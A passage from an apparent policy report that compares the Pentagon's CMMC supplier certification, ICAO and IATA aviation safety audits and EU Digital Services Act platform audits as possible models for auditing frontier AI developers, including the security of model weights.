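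Goodfire's work doesn't fit on the scale, because it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers and its announced purpose isn't to give outsiders a conclusion about the company. Transluce could reach AAL-2 on release decisions in 2027 if it gets the minutes and can interview the people who disagreed with a launch. The four assessments can't be combined into a higher level for the whole company, because they leave the same areas unexamined.

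OpenAI could raise the level considerably without opening every file. It could let Apollo choose some of the interviewees and an internal model that wasn't on the agreed list. It could also extend the work beyond four months so that the assessors are still there when OpenAI trains its next model. These changes wouldn't reveal more trade secrets to the public, because OpenAI could still ask for redactions.

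## The Pentagon's security certification of its suppliers

The work announced for OpenAI's assessors does not cover security, but the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) has a detailed method for auditing its suppliers' security. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an assessor goes through a fixed list of requirements and marks each one met or not met. CMMC is meant to protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as the engineering drawings for a part.

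### From the supplier's word to an outside assessor

Since 2016, the department has required suppliers that handle such information to meet 110 security requirements set out in SP 800-171, a publication of the US standards agency NIST. Before the certification existed, the department relied on suppliers' own statements that they met the requirements, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A supplier that admitted a gap therefore had to compete for contracts with others that might have the same gap and not mention it.

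In 2019, the department's Inspector General found that suppliers were not implementing the requirements consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Congress then told the department to create a consistent framework, and the department set up CMMC in 2020. It simplified the programme after suppliers complained about its complexity and cost.

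The certification now has three levels. At Level 1, suppliers that hold only basic contract information check themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements. Some Level 2 suppliers may assess themselves, but under the full programme those with defence-related information need an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which DoD CIO's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* describes as aimed at advanced persistent threats. These are skilled attackers, often working for states, who can stay inside a network for months. The department's own inspectors carry out Level 3 assessments.

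### What happens in a Level 2 assessment

The supplier chooses and pays an authorised assessment firm, which it can find through an online marketplace. The Cyber AB, the private body that runs the marketplace, authorises the firms under a contract for which the department pays nothing. Before a firm can assess anyone, government inspectors must assess its own systems at Level 2. This is sensible because the firm will hold notes on its clients' weaknesses. A lead assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The Cyber AB also decides appeals that a supplier and its assessor can't settle. Frontier AI has no accreditation system like this yet.

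The supplier first needs a security plan that describes every system the assessment will cover. The assessor then follows NIST's companion document, SP 800-171A, as the law firm MWE notes. SP 800-171A breaks each requirement into smaller objectives, which the assessor can check by reading documents, interviewing staff or testing systems.

One requirement, for example, is to limit unsuccessful login attempts. The assessor reads the policy, which requires an account to lock after five wrong passwords, and an administrator explains how the system does this. The assessor then enters six wrong passwords. If the account is still open, the requirement is not met. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, one failed objective fails the whole requirement. Draft policies and working papers don't count as evidence.

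The assessor still has to use some judgment. A requirement can count as met despite a temporary fault if the supplier has a plan for fixing it and can show progress. It can also count as met despite a permanent exception if the security plan describes the exception and any measures that reduce the risk. For instance, a factory might have an old milling machine that can't run modern security software, and keep it off the network to reduce the risk. The assessor examines all 110 requirements and reaches a finding on each, so the work is closer to reasonable assurance than to limited assurance.

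A certificate lasts three years, and each year the supplier must affirm that it still complies. No outside assessor has to return before the certificate expires, so for much of the cycle the Pentagon is again relying on the supplier's own assurance.

### How 90 points can pass and 107 can fail

The assessor starts at 110 points and subtracts the value of each unmet requirement. According to the lists in the eCFR text, 42 requirements are worth five points each, because without them an attacker could seriously exploit the network or steal the information. Another 14 are worth three points each because failing to meet them has a more limited effect, and 51 are worth one. Two more can lose the supplier either three or five points, depending on how much it has done to meet them. The last requirement, the security plan, has no point value because the assessor can't complete an assessment without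 it. A supplier that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would score −203.

A supplier that meets every requirement gets a final certificate. A supplier that misses some can get a conditional certificate if it puts them in a remediation plan, a list of what it will fix and when. CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, which reproduces the rule, shows that only selected requirements can go on this list. The supplier must also score at least 88 points, which is 80% of the maximum.

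According to Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones*, suppliers can't defer requirements worth three or five points, with one exception. A supplier that encrypts its information with software the government hasn't validated loses three points but may defer the fix. SamSearch's *CMMC-AB Updates POA&M Rules for Level 2 Assessments* adds that the rule also bars suppliers from deferring six requirements worth fewer points, including escorting visitors.

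The results below are invented.

| Supplier | What the assessor finds | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 unmet one-point requirements, all deferrable | 90 | Conditional certificate |
| B | Only administrators and remote users need a second login step, such as a code from a phone (−3) | 107 | No certificate |
| C | Nobody scans the systems for known weaknesses (−5) | 105 | No certificate |
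| D | Encryption without government validation (−3) and ten deferrable one-point requirements | 97 | Conditional certificate |
| E | 23 unmet one-point requirements, all deferrable | 87 | No certificate |

Supplier B has the best score and only one fault, yet it fails, while supplier A passes with 20 faults. The scoring rule gives B partial credit for protecting its most important accounts, but the remaining deduction is too large for B to defer the fix. This strict result is defensible because a thief with one stolen password could log on at B's offices as an ordinary employee, and the other 109 requirements might not stop what the thief did next.

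Suppliers A and D have 180 days to fix everything on their lists and pass a second check. The contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025) lets the department award them contracts in the meantime. If anything is still open on day 180, they lose their conditional status and have to start a new assessment. Illinois does not set a deadline like this for AI developers.

### The suspension

Suppliers began assessing their own security under the Pentagon's certification programme on 10 November 2025, and many would have needed an outside certificate for new contracts a year later. The department suspended that phase on 13 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification*. In a memo of 3 September, it told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from contracts. The 110 security requirements still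 apply, and government inspectors will check selected suppliers.

MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and warned in March that the department had not documented how it would handle a shortage. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) says the government cited more than 100,000 companies in need of assessment. On a three-year cycle, each of the 92 firms would have to assess about 360 of them a year.

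Magna5, which advises defence contractors on compliance, replies that many assessors had free capacity for months because suppliers weren't ready. Both accounts could be right, because assessors can have spare time while certificates are voluntary and far too little once every contract requires one.

The argument from cost is weaker. The department estimated that an assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is a lot for such a small firm, but the price included preparation and any repairs needed to pass. Suppliers have to meet the 110 requirements whether or not anyone checks, so the suspension saves them only part of that cost.

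SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that over half of the suppliers who responded to the department's consultation supported the CMMC pause. But many of the costs they complained about were for software licences, specialised systems and documentation, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by a company that sells CMMC services. Respondents also didn't always know which information they had to protect.

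Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined options for short- and medium-term changes, including clearer marking of sensitive information and a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had approved none of them by the end of October, and it has announced no date for restarting the assessments.

Some large contractors may keep requiring outside checks anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer survey in which only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and 39.5% hadn't decided. The survey came from Redspin, another company that sells CMMC services.

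For everyone else, the main deterrent to an inflated score is the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue contractors that make false statements to get paid. Mondaq's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension increases this legal risk. But someone has to discover the false score first, which was the outside assessor's job.

The public can read the requirements, the scoring rule and the list of assessment firms, but not a supplier's score. Results go into a government database, where contracting officers check them before awarding a contract. This suits a programme with one large customer that can refuse to buy. An insurer or a member of the public worried about an AI developer has no such database.

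### Could an assessor score the protection of model weights this way?

The best-known scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. The two right-hand columns below are a rough comparison with CMMC, and there is no official conversion.

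| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Nearest CMMC level, by aim | Evidence needed beyond a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Level 1 | Little |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Level 2 | Attempts to break in from outside |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Level 2, and parts of Level 3 | Attempts that start from an employee's account |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Level 3 | Long covert attempts by a very skilled team |
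| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | None | More than a commercial tester could supply |

A CMMC assessor checks whether the supplier has taken the listed measures. To place a developer on RAND's scale, an auditor has to judge whether its security is adequate, which means predicting whether a certain kind of attacker would fail. RAND also suggests measures for each level, so an auditor could begin by checking for those.

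A checklist could cover much of the security at Northmere, the fictional developer. An assessor can check whether the company has a record of every copy of its weights, whether the storage system requires two people to approve a new copy, and whether it limits how fast data can leave. Each question has a definite answer, and the assessor can test most of them in a day or two.

CMMC's point values would be a poor fit for AI developers, though. Its nearest equivalent to the two-person rule is a requirement to divide duties so that nobody can do harm without an accomplice. A supplier that doesn't meet this requirement loses one point and can defer it for 180 days. That is reasonable for a workshop with five employees, but at Northmere one employee could take the company's most valuable asset by copying the newest weights. The two-person rule should therefore be one of the requirements that a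 developer can't defer.

CMMC's rule against deferring heavily weighted requirements is probably the best part to borrow. An attacker needs only one way in, and a total score can hide one serious failure among many well-run controls. An AI baseline could drop points altogether and list the dozen or so failures that rule out a pass.

AI developers would have less trouble than defense contractors in determining what falls within scope. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, told the House subcommittee that contractors can't protect information properly when the government hasn't identified it. Model weights are easier to recognise than sensitive engineering data, although an assessor would have to account for checkpoints and compressed copies as well as the finished model.

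### Penetration tests as evidence

A list can't cover attacks that nobody thought of when writing it. An auditor can look for those through penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in with the company's permission. Northmere might put a dummy file the size of its weights in the same storage system and give the testers an ordinary contractor's account and three weeks. Suppose that on day nine they persuade an engineer with emergency rights to "restore a backup" and send the file to an outside server. The auditor would then have proof that someone could have stolen the weights, even if the storage system had passed every item on the list.

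An auditor learns much less when the testers fail than when they succeed. Three weeks without success suggests that a similar team with similar time would struggle, but it is weak evidence about a state that can bribe staff, tamper with hardware before delivery, or wait two years. Commercial testers can't legally do some of these things, so for SL4 and SL5 an auditor would also need to reason from the system's design, ideally with help from a government that knows how such attackers work.

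Before the test starts, the auditor should therefore agree on the kind of attacker the testers will imitate. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, the auditor can use the attackers named there as the testers' brief. Without a brief, a developer could commission an easy test and report that the testers failed to break in.

AI tools may make penetration tests much cheaper. The Pentagon's suspension has revived the question of whether automated testing could replace independent assessment, and McGraw argues in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance* that it can't. Automated tests can run every night, which suits a developer whose systems change weekly, and Davies has said that CMMC needs to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. But software that probes a network wouldn't detect that two approvers share an office and know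 each other's passwords. An assessor might find that out by talking to them. A developer that runs its own tests can also leave out the system it is worried about.

The full results would be a guide for thieves, so they can't be public. The auditor could still publish what kind of attacker the test represented, where the testers started, how long they had and whether they got the file. It could send the route they took only to the developer and the regulator.

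## Aviation: how ICAO audits states and publishes the scores

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the standards for international flying. Its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme checks whether each state can make its airlines, airports and air traffic controllers follow those standards, and anyone can look up the scores. Unlike the Pentagon's assessors, who examine companies, ICAO audits governments, and it stresses that it does not directly audit airlines.

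### From a fixed cycle to continuous monitoring

ICAO's members agreed to the audits in 1997, according to *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010). The programme began in January 1999 because of widespread concern about how well governments were supervising aviation. At first it covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005, ICAO extended the programme to all its safety standards and began doing about 40 audits a year, to audit every state at least once by the end of 2010.

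The six-year cycle was costly, and Donoghue criticises it for treating all nations equally. A country with few flights and a good record could take up the time of auditors whom a worse-run country needed more. Since January 2013, ICAO has instead collected information from states continuously through an online system. It uses this information, earlier results and air traffic volume to decide where to send auditors. It can also demand documents, and a state that doesn't answer properly can receive a finding for that alone.

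ICAO still visits states rarely. It carried out only 20 audits and other activities in 2025, while states postponed seven, according to Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in the newsletter *USOAP Insight*. Costa Rica's 2017 score remained in force until an audit in late 2025. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, told the newsletter that ICAO needs to explore time limits for old results, though it hasn't decided on any yet.

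A state can't choose a lenient auditor, because ICAO picks the team and funds the programme from its own budget and voluntary contributions. But those contributions come from the states it audits, and ICAO (2025) says the programme increasingly depends on them. Governments also lend many of the auditors. At the end of 2024, ICAO had 114 qualified auditors and experts available.

### Eight elements and 790 questions

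ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements". The first five cover what a state must set up, and the last three cover whether the state puts it into practice. This resembles the distinction between the design of a control and its operation. The averages below, for 159 states, come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

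| Critical element | What the state needs | World average, 2014 | World average, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, staff and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with clear duties and enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Technical staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
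| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks before a person or company receives a licence or certificate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections of those who already hold one | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Follow-up until someone has fixed the problem, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

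Scores for the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points over the decade, while scores for the last three rose by only 3.7. Governments improved their laws and staffing faster than their inspections and follow-up. AI regulation could develop the same gap, since California and Illinois have so far mostly done work that belongs to the first two elements.

Auditors score a state using a standard list of "protocol questions". The edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024 had 790. Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight technical areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. For surveillance, an auditor could ask whether the authority has a yearly inspection plan for its airlines and then look for the inspectors' reports. The auditor marks each answer either satisfactory or not satisfactory. If the auditor can't get enough evidence, the state receives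 a finding.

ICAO calls the resulting score "effective implementation":

score = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country can skip questions that don't apply to it, such as those about supervising manufacturers if it doesn't design or build aircraft. Suppose the same 40 of the 790 questions don't apply to two invented countries, which leaves 750 for each.

| Elements | Applicable questions | Country A: satisfactory | Country B: satisfactory |
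|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 480 (96%) |
| 6. Licensing | 130 | 104 (80%) | 91 (70%) |
| 7. Surveillance | 70 | 56 (80%) | 21 (30%) |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | 50 | 40 (80%) | 8 (16%) |
| Total | 750 | 600 (80%) | 600 (80%) |

Both countries score 80%. Country B has excellent laws, but it rarely inspects its airlines and hardly ever makes them fix anything. The total hides this because every question counts equally and most of them concern the first five elements. (The Pentagon's certification avoids part of this problem by giving some requirements five times the weight of others.)

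ICAO also calculates a score for elements 6 to 8, which would be 80% for country A and 48% for country B, and another for the questions that matter most to operational safety. It shows states both scores in the online system. The public viewer described in ICAO's *USOAP Results* presents the score by technical area, so readers might not notice a failure to inspect if it is spread across all eight areas.

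A country's total score can hide a weak technical area. Costa Rica scored 61.9% overall, not far below the world average, but only 39.24% for personnel licensing, down from 91.3% in 2017, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*.

ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average audit score had reached 69% in 2025. South Africa scored 94.99%, which puts it seventh according to ATC News' *South Africa's aviation body makes history with latest ICAO audit score* (2026). At the end of 2024, 54 of the 187 audited states were below 60%.

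### What happens after a bad result

A state with findings must draw up a corrective action plan. ICAO changes a question back to satisfactory only after checking evidence that the state has resolved every deficiency in the finding. It can check a new regulation from its headquarters, but it normally has to send a team to see whether inspectors are doing their jobs.

Nigeria scored about 70% in 2023. It then analysed the causes, carried out a corrective action plan and received a validation team in April 2026. Premium Times' *Nigeria improves in aviation safety rating to 91.4% after ICAO audit* (2026) reported a preliminary result of 91.4%, and allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (2026) later put it at 91.30%.

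A rise of 21 points in under three years is impressive, but unlike a new audit, a validation mission mainly rechecks earlier findings, so it may miss what has deteriorated since. When ICAO compared full audits of the same states over ten years, 50 scores had risen and 39 had fallen, and the falls averaged about 15 points. Much of the work to fix problems also remains unfinished. Auditors issued 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985.

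ICAO has a separate warning, independent of the score, for the most serious failures. It declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets someone, such as an airline, keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate safety risk. If the state doesn't deal with the concern quickly, ICAO puts a red flag beside its name on the public website. ICAO also says a concern doesn't necessarily mean there is a particular safety deficiency at an airline or airport, which is hard to reconcile with the "immediate safety risk" in its own definition.

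In 2015, ICAO gave Thailand 90 days to address such a concern. Thailand didn't do enough in that time and became one of 13 countries with a red flag, GantNews reported. From April 2016, an arm of the British aviation authority helped Thailand improve its supervision, and ICAO eventually lifted the concern, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

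The pressure comes mostly from other governments, which receive the full technical details and can act on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also runs its own programme to check whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country in Category 2 can't start new services to the United States or add routes or aircraft to existing ones. The FAA downgraded Costa Rica in 2019 and restored it to Category 1 in 2021. La Nación warns that the new ICAO score could affect this rating, though a low score doesn't automatically lead to a downgrade.

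This arrangement penalizes airlines for their government's failings, which may seem unfair to those that are well run. But it gives the whole industry a reason to want a competent regulator at home. Frontier AI developers have little incentive of this kind today.

### From confidential reports to public scores

The public couldn't read any of the audit results at first. In March 2006, the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed to more openness, and by the end of that year 87 of the 189 member states had let ICAO post extracts from their older audits, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

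By mid-2008, every state had agreed to publish either the final report of its next audit or a one-page chart rating each critical element from 1 to 10. AeroSafety World (2008) found results for 28 states online. Fourteen had posted the report, which averaged 152 pages, and the other 14 had posted only the chart. Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had published full summary reports of their first audits but chose the chart for the second.

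The reports were much more useful than the bar charts because they explained what the auditors had found, whether the government accepted it, and what was stopping the government from fixing it. A reader could learn, for instance, that a parliament was holding up new safety rules.

According to ICAO, states now sign an agreement that lets it publish their results and any red flags. The public can compare the scores of audited states, and other governments can see the detailed findings. In Illinois, by contrast, even state officials will get an audit report that the developer has redacted.

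ICAO publishes less from its audits of aviation security, which deal with bombs and hijackers, because a published weakness could help an attacker. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* says that member states get two charts for each audited country on a secure website. The public can see world averages, such as 70.65% compliance with the security standards at the end of 2024. It can also see that 11 states had a total of 24 unresolved security concerns, but not which states they were.

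An AI auditor could likewise reserve security weaknesses for regulators, but the aviation precedent does not support keeping everything else secret too.

### Do the scores predict accidents?

ICAO's own evidence doesn't show whether a country that scores 90% is safer than one that scores 60%, because it doesn't include the scores of individual countries. It compares the number of fatal accidents since 1975 with the number there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued while traffic grew. The actual number fell far below the projection, but aircraft and training also improved in those years, and ICAO acknowledges that several efforts contributed.

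A proper test would be difficult because fatal accidents are rare. ICAO counted four in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 200,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident about every 45 years. Its oversight could collapse and recover several times before any effect appeared in its accident record.

For example, Business Day's *SA ranks eighth globally in world's safest aviation systems* (2026) quotes the head of South Africa's aviation authority, who links the country's high score to more than four decades without a fatal accident on a commercial airline. But those decades include 2017, when the country's score was lower, at 87.39%. South Africa already had no fatal accidents by this measure, so its record couldn't improve as its score rose.

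Researchers could pool data from many countries and include less serious accidents, but they would have to separate the effect of oversight from that of wealth, older aircraft, bad weather and poor runways. Countries with weak oversight may also be worse at investigating and reporting accidents, which would make them look safer than they are. Accident investigation has the lowest world average of the eight technical areas, at 56.1%.

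The score may still be useful as a measure of what a regulator can do. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* says the programme aims to assess a state's oversight capability, not how fully the state has implemented each standard. A score of 95% is not the chance of a safe flight or a safety rating for an airline.

### The airlines' own audit

The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), runs a separate audit for airlines. In the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), auditors from accredited organisations check an airline's operations against a common set of standards. An airline that passes goes on a public registry for two years and must pass again to stay on it. IATA requires its members to be on the registry.

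| Question | ICAO's programme | IOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes the audit? | A government | An airline |
| Who sets the standards? | Member states, through ICAO | The airlines' association |
| Who does the audit? | ICAO's team, including experts on loan from governments | Accredited audit organisations |
| What can the public see? | A percentage score and any red flag | Whether the airline is on the registry |
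| How long does the result last? | No fixed limit | Two years |

A lower accident rate among airlines on the registry wouldn't prove that the audit prevents accidents, because well-run airlines with modern aircraft pass more easily and would probably have fewer accidents anyway. A better test would follow the same airlines before and after they joined, and compare them with similar airlines that didn't.

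IOSA may be an easier model for the White House Accord's signatories than ICAO's programme, because companies can set up a similar scheme without a treaty. They would need common standards, a way to accredit auditors and a registry that lists developers only while they keep passing audits. The Accord provides none of these yet. An industry that controls its own standards can also keep them low, which is one reason to involve governments too, and to have someone check the governments.

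### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is the best-known proposal to copy the ICAO model. It calls on states to create an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or individual AI projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. It also draws on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering, and on the IMO, the shipping agency. The IMO has just finished its first compulsory round of audits, which covered 168 states, according to PortNews' *IMO completes first-ever mandatory audit sweep of 168 member states*.

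Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to those jurisdictions. A state might have to adopt both rules to get its own certificate, so that it couldn't have access to the others' markets while helping uncertified jurisdictions avoid the rules.

Suppose the fictional developer Northmere is in a country that wants a certificate. The international auditors would question the national regulator instead of examining Northmere's storage system. They would ask whether the law lets the regulator's inspectors see the log of weight copies, how many qualified inspectors it has, when they last visited, and what it did when they found a copy with only one approval. A regulator with good rules and two overworked inspectors would do well on the second element and badly on the third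 and seventh.

Auditing regulators instead of companies has an advantage when governments don't trust each other. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors near its companies' model weights, but either might let an international team examine its regulator's procedures and a selection of its inspection reports. Certifying countries that have no frontier developer yet would also help, because a company couldn't then escape strict rules by moving its computers to a country without them.

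But states would first have to agree on the standards. ICAO's audit questions come from the 1944 Chicago Convention and the detailed standards that states have added to it. The audits started more than half a century after the convention. For frontier AI, countries haven't agreed how well a developer should protect its model weights or how much risk is too much. An international auditor could check that a regulator enforces its own national rules, but a country with very weak rules could easily pass.

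The small number of countries involved may be a harder problem. Most frontier developers are American and most of the others are Chinese. A world average based on two or three regulators would mean little, and experts on loan from one of the two governments would often be judging the other. The threat of lost market access would also be less convincing. The United States can restrict Costa Rica's airlines without much harm to itself, but a country that banned products containing American AI would lose access to many of the best models and much of the software built on them.

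Even in aviation, outside pressure has limits when a state is large and willing to accept the consequences. Aviation Week's *ICAO Places Red Flag On Russia's Ability To Oversee Commercial Fleet* reported that ICAO had red-flagged Russia over its ability to supervise its commercial aircraft. Russia was still among the states with an open concern at the end of 2024.

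## Yearly audits of large online platforms under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. The DSA is separate from the AI Act and deals mainly with illegal content, advertising, and harm to users and society. Its audits are a closer match for frontier AI than ICAO's are, because they cover a few dozen services, many of them run by technology companies that change their products constantly. Auditors have completed three rounds and have had the most trouble with duties that the law leaves vague.

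### Who needs an audit and who does it

A service qualifies when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it. The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, bringing the total to 28 (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. OpenAI's auditor must finish the first report by the end of December 2027, just before the audit duty in Illinois begins. The report will cover duties under the Digital Services Act, such as protecting children, but not the security of model weights.

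The platform chooses the auditor and, under Article 37 of the DSA, pays for the audit. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must not have provided other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to provide any in the 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Illinois has no such limits for auditors of AI developers.

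The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details. Even an occasional test of a platform's content moderation counts as another service, but a firm that audits the company's accounts can still audit the platform. The platform must give its auditor access to data, computer systems, test environments, staff and premises, and must not influence the choice of samples or tests. This access is much broader than the access to "materials" that Illinois promises its auditors.

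The auditor examines every duty that applies to the service and must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. There are three possible conclusions on each duty:

- positive, if the platform complied;
- positive with comments, if it complied but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't change the conclusion;
- negative, if it did not comply.

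A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 80 audited duties and a 6% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion would be under 1%. The overall opinion therefore says little about how well a platform is doing, and readers have to look at the individual duties. (ICAO's total score has the opposite fault, because good laws can make up for missing inspections.)

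### From the audit to the published report

Each audit period starts where the previous one ended, so a platform can't leave any period unaudited. The platform must send the finished report to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform must also write an implementation report within one month of receiving the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but it must give its reasons and describe anything it has done instead.

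The platform must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit report. For the first round, the deadline was 28 November 2024, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. The platform can remove confidential information from the public version, as well as details that would expose weaknesses in its security, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator still get the full text, with the reasons for each removal.

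The rules don't require the auditor to review the implementation report. Forvis Mazars, an audit firm, told the Commission that such a review would be consistent with the rest of the scheme. Without one, a platform can announce a fix that no independent party has to check until the next yearly audit.

### The results so far

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). In the second round, only AliExpress and X changed auditors. KPMG compared the published reports in its *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) and *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Its figures are the most complete available, though KPMG has an interest in how the regime looks.

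| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact counts 18 negative reports in 2024, probably because it includes the two without an overall opinion. The percentages for individual duties add up to 100%, so KPMG seems to have left out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. In 2024, nine of the 19 services had several such duties. Two more services, Temu and XNXX.com, had not published an audit report by December 2025.

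The results for 2025 differ greatly from one duty to another.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Report on content moderation | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
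| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

(Percentages don't always add up to 100% because of rounding.) Auditors were toughest on duties where they could compare a notice with a deadline or a report with a list of required contents. On systemic risks, which in the DSA are dangers to society such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, they found few outright failures but added comments to more than 40% of the reports. The difference is probably because a late notice is easier to prove, since platforms are unlikely to be eight times better at assessing their effect on society than at sending a notice on time.

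Some changes between the rounds suggest that companies act on recommendations. Negative conclusions on how platforms process reports of illegal content fell from 36% to 14%, and those on explaining restrictions to users fell from 26% to 5%. But negative conclusions on notifying people of decisions rose from 15% to 43%, and KPMG found little evidence that the fixes last. The two rounds also covered different sets of services, because four were new in 2025.

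The 2025 audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025) has a separate category for failures that the company repaired during the audit period or under its implementation plan. This is worth copying because readers can see both repaired and open failures and tell them apart.

Some of the third round's reports were still unpublished when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the rest on 1 December 2026, so there is no full count yet. The review found that Pornhub had again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Progress is also getting harder to follow because Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one much shorter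 document, and several companies changed how they score risk.

### The first audit of X

FTI's 2024 report on X, which is 350 pages long, is the best example of how a demanding auditor can apply a vague duty. The DSA requires X to assess how its recommender system (the software that chooses which posts each user sees), content moderation, advertising and use of data affect systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be.

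FTI looked for X's analysis of each of these factors and found basic gaps. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts online created risks.

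FTI gave negative conclusions on X's assessment of these factors and on its measures to reduce the risks. It reached no conclusion on the duty to keep supporting documents because it couldn't verify that X had kept or even created them. No other auditor in the first round gave a negative conclusion on managing systemic risk. To reach its negative conclusions, FTI only had to show that X had left out things any serious assessment would include, without deciding how much disinformation is tolerable.

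Another vague duty in the DSA is to write terms and conditions in plain, intelligible language. Holznagel (2025) notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that FTI applied readability tests to X's text and disclosed the benchmark. X could dispute the choice of test, but it could see what standard FTI had applied.

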